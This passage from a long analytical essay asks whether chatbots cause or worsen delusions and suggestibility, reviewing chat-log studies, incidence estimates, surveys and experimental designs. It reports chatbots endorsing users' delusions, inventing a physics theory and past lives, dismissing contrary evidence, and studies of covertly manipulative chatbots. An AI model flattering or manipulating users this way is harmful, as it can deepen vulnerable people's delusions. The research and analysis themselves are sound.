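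The first point is correct, and Moore and colleagues make it too. Since they excluded logs without delusions, their figures can't be used to estimate how common delusions are among chatbot users. Etienne Brisson, founder of the Human Line Project, told Futurism that the findings are consistent with 350 cases submitted to his organisation. But those people also came forward because they or someone close to them had been harmed, and some of the 19 logs came through the same organisation. Still, a selected sample can show that certain conversations took place, and OpenAI doesn't deny in its reply that they did.

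The point about newer models is harder to judge, because Moore and colleagues had too few logs with GPT-5 to compare it with GPT-4o. Where they could identify the model, 81% of messages involved GPT-4o and 12% GPT-5. The GPT-5 logs also contained sycophancy and delusions. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the model "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*.

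Tests by other researchers had mixed results. One team rated chatbots' replies by psychiatric standards and found no statistically meaningful difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o, a member told The Washington Times (2026). The study could still have missed a real difference in safety. 404 Media describes another study, in which researchers posed as a delusional user in conversations with five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Some models gave riskier replies than others, and the safer ones became more cautious as the conversations went on, so long conversations don't necessarily make chatbots more compliant. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how the newest ones respond.

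### Who introduced the belief?

Moore and colleagues' short summaries of the logs suggest that some users brought the idea with them, including one who gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness and superintelligence. In other logs, the chatbot seems to have supplied the idea. One user came to believe that they had invented a way to see into the future, based on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of some physics, and decided to notify space agencies. Another asked for mind-blowing insights, and the chatbot invented a physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which it and the user then developed together.

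Some of the beliefs started as fiction. One user was writing a screenplay, became attached to a recurring character, and had the chatbot play the part. The user developed romantic feelings after the chatbot wrote love letters. In such cases it is hard to tell who first suggested that the character was real, since both had been writing as if it were.

Micky Small, whom CBS News interviewed, was also writing stories with ChatGPT. When she asked how long they had been working together, it replied that it had been a year and a half, but that it thought they had been "building worlds" for "much longer". Small already believed in past lives and wanted to know more. The details came from ChatGPT, which told her that she had lived thousands of lives, including one as a French cabaret singer and another as an Egyptian priestess.

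Ms. A's conversations and those in the transcript that Lopez analysed followed a similar course. The user brought a wish or a loosely held belief, and the chatbot added details the user could hardly have predicted. These details are the most likely examples of suggestion in the records, because the chatbot stated them as facts and often gave no reasons. However, someone who already believes in past lives needs much less persuading to accept the detail about the cabaret singer than someone who doesn't. Small's acceptance of such details would therefore not show that the conversation had made her more suggestible.

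In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same 19 people's chat logs to estimate how strongly users and chatbots influenced each other. They classified 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. In their statistical model, each such message makes later ones more likely, and this effect weakens with every turn. They estimated how strong the effect is at first and how quickly it fades in four cases: user to chatbot, chatbot to user, user to the same user's later messages, and chatbot to its own later messages.

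Removing the route from chatbot to user made the statistical model fit the logs much less well. The chatbot's recent messages helped predict whether the user would endorse a delusion, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. This counts against a simple account in which the chatbot only echoed users.

Users' influence on the chatbot started out about four and a half times as strong as the chatbot's influence on users, but it lost half its strength in 0.46 turns, compared with 0.81 for the chatbot's. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users cause sharp, brief increases in delusional content and that chatbots have a longer-lasting influence. For a single message, the difference in duration is small. The chatbot's influence becomes the larger of the two only after about two turns, when less than a fifth of it is left. Its influence could build up over a conversation because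 chatbots endorsed delusions so often.

The strongest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. In about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, this influence had raised the odds of another delusional message more than sevenfold. Users' influence on themselves was that strong in fewer than 3% of their messages. This makes sense because a chatbot works by continuing the conversation so far. Starting a new chat should interrupt the process, but some users found ways around this. One asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another.

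These estimates rely on the order of messages, which can't prove that one message caused another. A user who has slept badly or just read a book about telepathy may write several delusional messages in a row whatever the chatbot replies. The classification also records what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. The model estimates how messages influence later ones, so it doesn't identify who first voiced each belief.

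### Did the users become readier to accept new claims?

Mehta and colleagues came close to measuring this by estimating how strongly each user's messages responded to the chatbot's. But their model assumes that this strength stays the same throughout each user's log. The total influence can grow if the chatbot endorses delusions more often, but each endorsement always has the same effect. Allowing that effect to change between the first month and the last would show whether users' messages came to follow the chatbot's more closely.

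The 28 codes are also of little help, because none of them records whether a user accepted a new claim. But one of Moore and colleagues' summaries describes such a case. A user who was discussing AI sentience showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted it. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that others had tried to suppress. The user may have come to trust the chatbot more and other sources less, though they had evidently not stopped looking at evidence.

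The codes also don't cover involuntary responses, but some of the chatbots' messages have the form of hypnotic suggestions. Moore and colleagues quote one in which the chatbot claimed to feel the user's feet on the earth and "the minerals pulling the ache down and out". A hypnotist treating pain might use almost the same words. If the user's ache then faded by itself, this would be a response to suggestion, but the extract contains only the chatbot's side. Another participant believed in "mind-to-mind communication" with the chatbot and ran experiments with it to test the idea. Thoughts that seem to arrive from someone else's mind would feel involuntary, but people with psychosis can have that experience without a chatbot.

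Psychosis also complicates the comparison with hypnosis. Stein and colleagues found in their review that psychosis was associated with giving way to leading questions, but not with unusually strong responses to direct suggestions. If Ms. A and Tan became easier to mislead while ill, the illness might explain it, and they would not necessarily have become easier to hypnotise.

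## Do chatbots cause these beliefs, and who is vulnerable?

Suppose the man with the fence is admitted to a psychiatric hospital, convinced that his neighbour is stealing the garden for a foreign government. He has spent most of the past month discussing this with a chatbot, and his family thinks the chatbot drove him mad. They may be right, but other explanations fit the same facts.

| Explanation | What would have happened without the chatbot | Evidence that would support it |
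|---|---|---|
| The chatbot caused the delusion | He would have stayed well | Psychosis is more common among people with access to chatbots than among similar people without it |
| The chatbot worsened a delusion that was already forming | He would have had a milder illness | He told friends of his suspicion before the chats, and it grew when the chatbot agreed and faded when it disagreed |
| The chatbot supplied the theme | He would have been just as ill, with a different delusion | More delusions contain ideas from chatbots, but no more people become deluded |
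| He used the chatbot more because he was falling ill | He would have been just as ill, and might have kept his wife up talking instead | He stopped sleeping or became agitated before the long chats began |

These explanations can also combine. The man might stop sleeping because he is falling ill, talk to the chatbot at three in the morning because nobody else is awake, and then get worse because it agrees with him.

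It can be hard to tell whether heavy chatbot use began before the illness did. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) write in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* that anxiety, depression and irritability usually appear two to four weeks before symptoms such as delusions. Someone who began chatting for hours a day two weeks before their first delusion may therefore already have been ill. They also note that people with psychosis have worked the technology of their day into their delusions for more than a century, so a person who would once have believed that the radio was sending them secret messages may now believe that ChatGPT is.

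Tong and colleagues conclude that existing reports can't reliably distinguish between several kinds of case, including people who firmly held odd ideas but were never psychotic. They call the phenomenon "AI-induced psychosis" but explain that they don't mean "induced" causally, a choice of words that seems likely to confuse people. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, likewise says that the evidence can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

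Doctors can sometimes judge what role a chatbot played in a single patient's case. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, they concluded that the chatbot was one of several factors in the patient's deterioration, but not the primary cause. This fits the second explanation in the table.

### How many users would fall ill anyway?

ChatGPT has so many users that some of them will develop psychosis every year whatever it says to them. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies of how often adults aged 18 to 64 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time. The average was 26.6 new cases a year per 100,000 people, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.0 to 31.7. OpenAI has reported more than 900 million weekly users. If they fall ill at the average rate, the number of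 new cases among them each year will be

900,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 239,000

or about 4,600 a week. With 1.2 billion users, it would be about 319,000 a year, or 6,100 a week.

The rate is only a rough guide to ChatGPT's users, because 79% of the studies Jongsma and colleagues reviewed were done in Europe. *The incidence of non-affective psychotic disorders in low and middle-income countries* reports rates of psychosis that is not part of mania or depression, ranging from 10 per 100,000 in São Paulo to 42 in rural Chandigarh. Even the lowest rate would mean 90,000 new cases a year among 900 million people.

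Age also affects the risk of psychosis. In an English study, *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders*, half of the people who developed psychosis were under 24 when they first sought help. *External validation of a prognostic model to improve prediction of psychosis* found yearly rates of psychosis of 96 and 51 per 100,000 among men aged roughly 21 to 40 in two sets of medical records. If ChatGPT's users are younger than the general population, we should expect psychosis to be more common among them.

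Most of these cases would have no obvious connection with ChatGPT. If someone had only asked it for a recipe before a breakdown, news reports wouldn't link the two. But suppose that one in a hundred of the 239,000 had been talking to it for hours about the ideas that became their delusions. About 2,400 cases a year would then look as if a chatbot had caused them, even if it had caused none. The Human Line Project had collected 350. The one in a hundred is a guess, and most such cases would never reach a support organisation, but a few hundred reports are clearly compatible with coincidence.

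They are also compatible with a good deal of harm. If chatbots increased new cases of psychosis by 5%, about 12,000 more users would develop it each year. Nobody could detect that increase by comparing the total with the international average, because the average's confidence interval extends more than 15% in each direction. A country with consistent health records might detect a smaller rise by comparing its own rates before and after chatbots became popular, though changes in drug use or migration could cause a similar rise.

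Coincidence also can't explain everything in the individual cases. The list of online traces that ChatGPT gave Ms. A seems to have contributed at least to the content of her delusion, though coincidence could explain why she became psychotic in a week when she was using the chatbot.

### OpenAI's estimate and the Danish records

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the 0.07% to 560,000 people, based on 800 million weekly users at the time.

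This is more than a hundred times the number of new cases we would expect by chance in a week, but the two numbers measure different things. The incidence rate counts people once, when they first fall ill. OpenAI's estimate can count someone who has had schizophrenia for twenty years again each week that signs of it appear in their messages. It also includes mania without psychosis.

Many of the 560,000 may not be ill. OpenAI warns that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Its figure corresponds to 7 users in 10,000. Suppose that 2 in 10,000 are psychotic or manic, and that OpenAI's system flags both, plus 5 of the other 9,998 by mistake. It would be right about 99.95% of healthy users, yet 5 of the 7 people it flagged would be healthy. The system could also miss people, since someone with severe delusions may not mention them to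 ChatGPT.

The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributed to anyone's symptoms. A change over time might be more informative. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable replies in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%, compared with the August version. If such replies had been causing or worsening many delusions, the share of users with signs of psychosis should have fallen after the update. If most of these users were ill regardless of ChatGPT, the share should have stayed about the same. OpenAI would have to count the same way each time to make this comparison, and it has warned that later measurements may not be comparable.

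Psychiatric records are a better source on who is ill, but a worse one on who uses chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 patients in the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist who suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, leads the research group. The researchers read the matching notes and judged that chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for 38 patients, 11 of whom had delusions.

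That is 0.07% of the patients, which matches OpenAI's percentage only by coincidence. Staff had not systematically asked patients about chatbots, so the search could find only cases that someone had written down. Østergaard calls them "the tip of the iceberg". Notes about harmful use became more common over time, but he attributes part of this increase to greater awareness among staff. Some patients also used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

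The researchers say their study doesn't document a causal link. A note about a patient's delusions involving ChatGPT could fit any of the four explanations. Østergaard nevertheless argues that people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder should be cautious about using chatbots. This seems reasonable, since a psychotic episode can do so much damage that precautions may be worth taking even without proof of the cause.

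### Asking psychologists and friends

The American Psychological Association surveyed psychologists in April 2026. The association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions, 36% said patients were becoming dependent on a chatbot, and 68% said patients felt supported or validated by one. These percentages appear to refer to psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots.

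The 15% is a share of psychologists, not of patients who use chatbots, and a psychologist with fifty patients could answer yes because of one of them. "Distorted thinking" is also much broader than psychosis, and could include a patient's conviction that one bad exam has ruined her life. The association invited more than 22,000 psychologists and received 1,242 responses, and those who had seen a worrying case may have been more likely to reply. The survey shows that a fair number of psychologists think they have seen such problems, but we can't use it to estimate how common the problems are.

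The psychiatrist Scott Alexander estimated the rate of "AI psychosis" directly in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to take a survey without telling them its subject, and 4,156 did. They reported 77 cases among their family, co-workers and hundred closest friends. Alexander assumed that each reader had about 150 such people, or 623,400 in total, which gives about one case for every 8,000 people. He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 and treated it as a yearly rate, because chatbots had been popular for about a year.

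People may not know which of their acquaintances count among their hundred closest friends. Alexander therefore also asked respondents how many people close to them were named Michael and how many had an identical twin. The answers implied rates of 1.2% and 0.3%, close to the known rates of 1.3% and 0.4%. However, it is much easier to know a friend's name than their mental state.

Sixty of the descriptions were clear enough to classify and seemed to involve at least mildly odd beliefs. In 19 of them, the person already had a psychotic, bipolar or similar disorder. Another 19 had some other major risk factor, such as using drugs that can induce psychosis. Sixteen had no reported risk factor and had only become somewhat eccentric, for example by taking up an implausible theory of mathematics. The remaining six had no reported risk factor and seemed fully psychotic. They made up a tenth of the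 sixty, so Alexander estimated the rate of such cases at 1 in 100,000 a year.

The six cases that met Alexander's strict definition could also be coincidence. Among 623,400 people, we would expect about 166 to develop a psychotic disorder in a year anyway. If only one in 28 of them had been talking intensely to a chatbot and had no risk factor that a friend knew about, that would account for all six. Even if chatbots caused all six, they would have increased the number of new psychoses by only about 4%, though that could still mean 9,000 people a year among 900 million users.

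Alexander presents his figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, and they are probably most useful for ruling out high rates. If chatbots were driving one in a thousand people obviously mad every year, his readers should have noticed several hundred cases among people close to them.

### Earlier illness, loneliness and lost sleep

More than half of Alexander's sixty cases involved an earlier illness or another major risk factor. This suggests that such people are overrepresented among those who become deluded while using chatbots. But they are also more likely than others to become deluded without using a chatbot. To find out whether chatbots are especially dangerous for people with bipolar disorder, researchers would need to compare bipolar patients who use chatbots with similar patients who don't.

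The same problem affects other apparent risk factors. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a review of 36 cases from the media, in which loneliness, earlier psychiatric illness and several hours of daily use were common. Serious problems took from less than 48 hours to several months to appear. Most of the people were male, but some excess of men would be expected anyway, because Jongsma and colleagues found that men were 1.44 times as likely as women to develop psychosis in general. Journalists' choices about which stories to report could also skew the sample.

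Tong and colleagues cite research in which loneliness and negative emotions predicted when people started conversations with a chatbot, and a theory that isolation helps to maintain psychotic beliefs. So lonely people may be more likely both to use a chatbot and to become deluded, even if the chatbot has no effect on them. The chatbot may also be more dangerous to them because they don't have friends around to question their beliefs.

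Lack of sleep is a particularly plausible link, because several people in the recorded cases had hardly slept. Alexander points out that poor sleep can trigger mania in people prone to it, and mania then makes them sleep even less. He suggests that delusions may work similarly. Someone who thinks he has discovered the secret of the universe is too excited to sleep, thinks less clearly the next day, and becomes more deluded. This is an argument by analogy that his survey didn't test. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* also lists disrupted sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people as harms that may come before a more serious breakdown.

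If lost sleep is the link, a chatbot could cause a psychotic episode without suggesting anything. A person with bipolar disorder who stays up for three nights discussing chess openings might become manic even if every reply is accurate and sensible. A new video game could have the same effect. The chatbot would be a cause of the episode, but we would have no reason to compare it to a hypnotist.

The psychiatrist Ragy Girgis, quoted in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, says that anyone who enters unusual or depressive ideas into a language model risks having them get worse. The 16 people in Alexander's survey who became eccentric without any reported risk factor are consistent with this, though some of them may have had their theories long before they used a chatbot. Alexander describes a relative who had his own theory of evolution and went back to work on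 it with the help of language models. Someone who knew him less well might have thought a chatbot had given him the idea.

### A month of daily conversations

The best way to separate the effects of chatbots from the characteristics of their users is to randomly assign people to use them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

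People who talked for longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so the chatbot may have made heavy users lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it more. Similarly, someone may talk to a chatbot because he is falling ill.

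The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable, but their results were small and mixed. For the same amount of use, people who used voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though these advantages faded among heavy users. This comparison is not fully random, because voice also led people to talk for longer. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent. Across all the groups, loneliness and socialising both fell a little over the month. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain these changes, because there was no group without a chatbot.

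We can learn little about delusions from the trial, which did not include them among its four main outcomes. The average participant talked for 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for about 28, whereas many of the people in the media cases talked for hours. The trial was also far too small, since at the average incidence rate we would expect only 0.02 new cases of psychosis among 981 people in four weeks. A group without chatbots would need about 75,000 people to produce even twenty cases in a year. A more practical trial could measure how strongly people hold mildly unusual beliefs, though researchers would then need other evidence to connect these beliefs with psychosis.

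### Suggestible before the chatbot, or because of it?

Some people readily accept a chatbot's claims because they have always been quick to believe what they're told. Others may become wholly engrossed in a conversation because they are high in absorption, the tendency to get caught up in experiences such as a story or an image. A correlation between such traits and trust in chatbots would help identify who is vulnerable, but it couldn't show that chatbots change anyone's suggestibility.

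In an exploratory analysis, Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. They may have arrived with that trust or developed it through good experiences with chatbots.

Suppose two women talk to a chatbot every night from January to June and take the Stanford hypnosis test at the beginning and end of that period. The first passes nine of the twelve suggestions both times, but by June she believes that she was once an Egyptian priestess. The second passes three in January and seven in June, and believes nothing unusual. Only the second woman's scores suggest that she has become more suggestible, and some of her increase may be ordinary variation between tests.

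Doctors normally meet only people like the first woman, and only in June. Suppose that 5% of users are highly suggestible before they start using a chatbot, and that they are ten times as likely as other users to develop delusions while using one. A psychiatrist who tested the patients would then find that about a third were highly suggestible, compared with 5% of all users, even if no chatbot had made anyone more suggestible.

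## How could a rise in suggestibility be measured?

A woman who uses a chatbot might pass three suggestions on a suggestibility scale in January and seven in June. To find out whether the chatbot caused the change, researchers would have to test many people like her and compare them with similar people who hadn't talked to it. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have given people a suggestibility scale before and after they used a chatbot.

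Several experiments have measured things other than suggestibility before and after a conversation with a chatbot. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and in some cases the chatbot had a hidden aim. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) used a similar design with a manipulative chatbot to test whether exposing its tactics helped. The survey in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) covered people's reasons for using AI and their attitudes towards it, and the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues measured outcomes such as loneliness. These designs can show that a belief or a mood changed, but not that people became more responsive to suggestions about anything else.

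Other studies measured suggestibility or something like it, but only as a fixed trait. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) examined belief in AI predictions about people's own behaviour, and measured how far participants agreed with statements such as "My friends think I'm easily fooled". *People who are easily hypnotized are more likely to be addicted* (Ellwood, 2020) reports an experiment in which students with higher smartphone addiction scores followed more hypnotic suggestions. Phone use may have made these students more suggestible, or suggestible people may be more prone to smartphone addiction.

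Researchers have measured a rise in suggestibility from other causes. Laughing gas increased responses to suggestion by about 10%, according to *Dental patients more suggestible under laughing gas* (2009), and the increase did not depend on what people expected the gas to do. Thirty people took the same test twice, once while breathing the gas and once while breathing air with extra oxygen, without being told which was which. A chatbot is harder to test this way because people notice when they are talking to one.

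### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Call the difference that a suggestion makes S:

S = average response with the suggestion − average response without it

The rise in suggestibility is then

rise = S after the chatbot − S after a control conversation

Suppose the researchers randomly assign people to one of the two conversations and then give everyone twenty short tasks. In ten, people hear a recorded suggestion, for example that an outstretched hand is getting heavier. The other ten are closely matched but leave out the suggestion, so people might hold out a hand for just as long without anyone mentioning its weight. The numbers in this table are invented.

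| Group | Responses with suggestion (of 10) | Responses without (of 10) | S | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control conversation | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | |
| Chatbot, if people become more suggestible | 5.6 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot, if people only say yes more often | 5.6 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 0 |

In both chatbot rows, people respond to an average of 5.6 suggestions, compared with 5.0 in the control group. A standard hypnosis scale records only these responses, so it would show the same increase in both cases. In the last row, however, people also report heavy hands more often when nobody has suggested anything. Their arms may be tired, or they may have got into the habit of agreeing. Counting these unprompted reports serves a similar purpose to the control group in Chan and colleagues' robbery experiment.

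The subtraction could hide a real increase in suggestibility if the chatbot also makes people more likely to say yes in general. Suppose it makes them say yes to a tenth of the items on which they would otherwise have said no. With suggestions, they would have said no to five items, so their score rises by 0.5. Without suggestions, they would have said no to nine, so it rises by 0.9. S then falls from 4.0 to 3.6. Having people rate how heavy the hand felt, instead of asking whether it felt heavy, would reduce this problem.

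### How many people would it take?

People differ in how much they respond to suggestion. If S has a standard deviation of 2.4, a rise of 0.6 is 0.25 standard deviations. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is 16/d², where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold. Here the number is

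16 ÷ 0.25² = 256

or 512 people in total. An effect half as large would need four times as many. But if a chatbot were as effective as a hypnotic induction, which adds about 1.46 responses out of ten, about 43 people in each group would be enough. A reasonably large experiment could therefore rule out the more dramatic claims about chatbots quite easily, while a small rise would take real effort to find.

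Testing people beforehand could reduce the number of participants needed. When Palfi and colleagues retested students within about half a year, the students' first and second scores correlated at 0.79. If S were that stable, adjusting for an earlier test would cut the number needed in each group from 256 to about 96. S is probably less stable, because it is the difference between two scores, each with its own random error.

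Testing people before as well as after can also distort the result. Palfi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people responded to 0.77 fewer suggestions out of ten the second time, perhaps because they were bored. If a chatbot raised scores by 0.6, a single group tested before and after would therefore seem to have become slightly less suggestible. A control group reduces this problem, since repeating the test should affect both groups equally. In an experiment on LSD and suggestibility, researchers instead divided the suggestions into two matched sets, so that volunteers didn't hear the same ones twice.

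Taking the same test twice also reveals the study's purpose. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, remarked that if researchers repeat a test after some treatment, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected". Researchers would do better to give the first test months earlier, as part of what looks like another study. Palfi and colleagues did something similar by inviting students who had taken a hypnosis test for a course. They think the boredom may also wear off after about five months.

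### Are participants responding to the researcher?

People might guess that the researchers expect a chatbot to make them suggestible, even if they haven't taken an earlier test. In a meta-analysis of mostly in-person experiments with students, changing people's beliefs about a study's hypothesis shifted their responses by 0.21 standard deviations on average, nearly as much as the rise of 0.25 in the invented example.

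The problem may be smaller online. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told some of their 2,252 participants what result the researchers expected. In one experiment, people divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger. Among those told that they were expected to give more than usual, 57% believed the hypothesis was that people would give a large share, compared with 14% of the control group. But this group gave an average of 35 cents, compared with 32 cents in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Woodley and colleagues conclude that demand alone is unlikely to explain effects larger than 0.20 standard deviations in studies like theirs.

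This is encouraging, but deciding how much money to share isn't much like responding to a suggestion. Generosity costs people money, whereas in a test of suggestion they report an experience, such as a hand growing heavy, and expecting the experience may help to produce it. Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, distinguish three ways people can meet a researcher's expectations: they can fake a response, deliberately imagine the experience, or produce the experience without realising that they are doing so. Corneille and Lush call the last phenomenological control, and they think it also explains responses to hypnosis. They cite an experiment in which people had to say whether samples of distilled water contained salt. None of the samples did, but in later interviews about 30% of the participants said they would testify at a murder trial that they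 had tasted it.

At the end of a study, researchers often ask participants what they thought it was about. Corneille and Lush are sceptical of this method. In one study they cite, researchers told participants the hypothesis at the start, but none admitted knowing it when interviewed afterwards.

Asking people who never take part may be more informative. Orne (1969) discussed controls of this kind in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*. For a chatbot experiment, researchers could show a separate group the instructions and a typical conversation, then ask them to predict how they would respond to each suggestion. If this group predicts that talking to the chatbot will increase responses, the participants may have expected this too. A rise that nobody predicted would be more convincing. According to Corneille and Lush, such studies are possibly the best controls available,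 though they can't prove that expectations caused a result.

A long argument about the rubber hand illusion shows how hard this is to settle. In the illusion, an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the participant's hidden hand at the same time, and many people begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia* found that people who respond strongly to suggestion also report a stronger illusion, which suggests that expectations may help to cause it. *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* disputes this. It cites a review that found little convincing evidence that a wish to please researchers explains results in psychology. The review recommended telling participants the hypothesis to see whether they respond differently. Lush and colleagues had tried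 giving people different instructions, but they explain in *Reply to: No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion* that these didn't change what people expected. A chatbot experiment that used this method would have to check, as Woodley and colleagues did, that people believed what they had been told.

### Expectations about AI, mood and tiredness

Expectation was part of what made inductions work in the hypnosis experiments, so its effects should count here too. If someone reads an article claiming that chatbots put people into trances, and therefore responds to more suggestions after using one, her suggestibility has risen. But the article would explain the rise at least as well as the chatbot does, and people who hadn't read it might not respond the same way.

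A balanced placebo design, like the one Kekecs and colleagues used to study hypnosis, can separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of what people are told about it. Researchers vary the two independently. Half of the people in each group would hear that their conversation is likely to make them more open to suggestion, and the rest would hear that it is likely to have no effect. If suggestibility rises only in those who expect it to, the expectation is causing the rise. If it rises equally in both, something about the conversation is causing it.

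People's prior beliefs about an AI can also affect how reliable, empathetic and effective they find it, according to research described in MIT Media Lab's *Trusting ChatGPT helps to improve it*. However, labelling a chatbot as AI doesn't always increase its influence. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* compared conversations labelled as human with conversations labelled as AI, and concluded that the chatbots reduced these beliefs despite being seen as AI.

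The choice of control conversation therefore matters. In the second study of *Just the facts*, the control group talked to GPT-5.2 for about as long as the other groups, but about American medicine, firefighters, or cats and dogs. A similar control in a suggestibility experiment would keep the screen, the typing and the AI label the same, so researchers could test whether a flattering or mystical conversation raises suggestibility more than a dull one. But if talking to any chatbot has the same effect, both groups would change equally and the researchers would miss the effect. To detect it, they would need another group who typed to a human for the same length of time, and ideally a further group who did a crossword.

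Mood and tiredness are easier to control for, though not completely. An hour with a chatbot might leave people cheerful from the praise or sleepy from the typing. Giving every group a session of the same length would remove most of the difference in tiredness. The researchers could also ask people how cheerful and alert they felt just before the suggestions, and have one group watch a cheerful film. If the film raised S by as much as the chatbot did, the chatbot would still have made people more suggestible, but probably by improving their mood rather than by acting like hypnosis.

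### Suggestions from someone else

If the chatbot gives the suggestions itself, a rise in measured suggestibility may only mean that people have come to trust the chatbot. To test whether people have become more suggestible in general, researchers must also use suggestions from a source unconnected to the chatbot.

After the chatbot session, a colleague of the researchers could invite some participants to a different study, in which a recorded human voice gives the suggestions. Other participants would receive the same suggestions, word for word, from the chatbot they had just used or from another company's chatbot. If S rises only for the familiar chatbot, the most likely explanation is trust in that chatbot. If it rises for both chatbots but not for the recording, people have probably come to trust AI more. There would be good evidence of a general increase only if S rose for the recording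 too.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests that attitudes to one chatbot can spread to others, though perhaps weakly. The study's stronger attempt to make a chatbot seem politically biased lowered people's ratings of that chatbot's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations, but lowered their trust in AI chatbots in general by only 0.10. Trust gained in a pleasant conversation might spread just as weakly, but nobody seems to have tested this.

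The experiment should also include misleading questions about a short story or film, since responses to these are almost uncorrelated with responses to direct suggestions. The researchers would need to say in advance which result they were looking for, because two kinds of suggestion and three sources would give them six chances of finding a rise by accident.

### Months of use

The whole session in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* took half an hour, whereas some people in the recorded cases talked to a chatbot for hundreds of hours. If a half-hour session had no effect on S, that would be good evidence against a quick, trance-like change, but weak evidence about the effects of months of use.

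Fang and colleagues' trial would have been a good opportunity to look for slower changes. About 327 people used each of its three versions of the chatbot, enough to detect a difference in S of about 0.22 standard deviations between any two groups if everyone had taken the test at the end. But since everyone used a chatbot, the trial couldn't have shown whether chatbot use in general makes people more suggestible. People also drop out of longer trials, and if those who become most absorbed stop answering the researchers' messages, the remaining participants may look misleadingly normal.

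Chat logs cover the months that trials miss, but they almost never contain data for the "without" column. A user may write that her chest feels warm after the chatbot says it will, but the log can't show how often it feels warm without the suggestion. An app could in principle collect the missing data by sometimes asking users how they feel without suggesting an answer. If it chose at random when to do so, the difference between answers with and without a suggestion would estimate S for each month. Users would have to agree to this first, and knowing about it might change their answers.

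Simulated users can't replace people in measuring suggestibility. A language model simulating a user can write that its arm feels heavy even though it has no arm. Its answers may show how people usually write about hypnosis, or how readily the model follows a prompt.

### Testing people who might be harmed

Psychiatrists most want to know about vulnerable people, such as those with bipolar disorder or a history of psychosis, but researchers also have the most reason to exclude them from trials. It would be wrong to give someone recovering from a delusion a month of flattering late-night conversations to see whether she relapses. But a finding of no effect in a trial of only healthy people may not apply to her.

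One way around this is to reduce people's exposure instead of increasing it, so that nobody takes on a risk from chatbot use that they aren't already taking. Researchers could find people who already use a chatbot for hours a day and randomly offer half of them help to cut down, or a version that disagrees more often and ends conversations at night. If heavy use had been keeping their suggestibility high, S should fall in this group compared with the others. Such a trial couldn't show how anyone's suggestibility first rose. Some people might also be distressed at losing a familiar companion, so a psychiatrist should be able to take participants out at any time.

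The suggestions can be fairly harmless. The scale that Palfi and colleagues used leaves out two items from an older test, a suggested dream and a suggested return to childhood, because they can bring back unpleasant memories. Riva and colleagues point out that ethical hypnosis ends by explicitly giving control back to the person, and a chatbot experiment should do the same. After asking misleading questions, researchers also need to tell participants which details were false, and should then check that they have accepted the correction.

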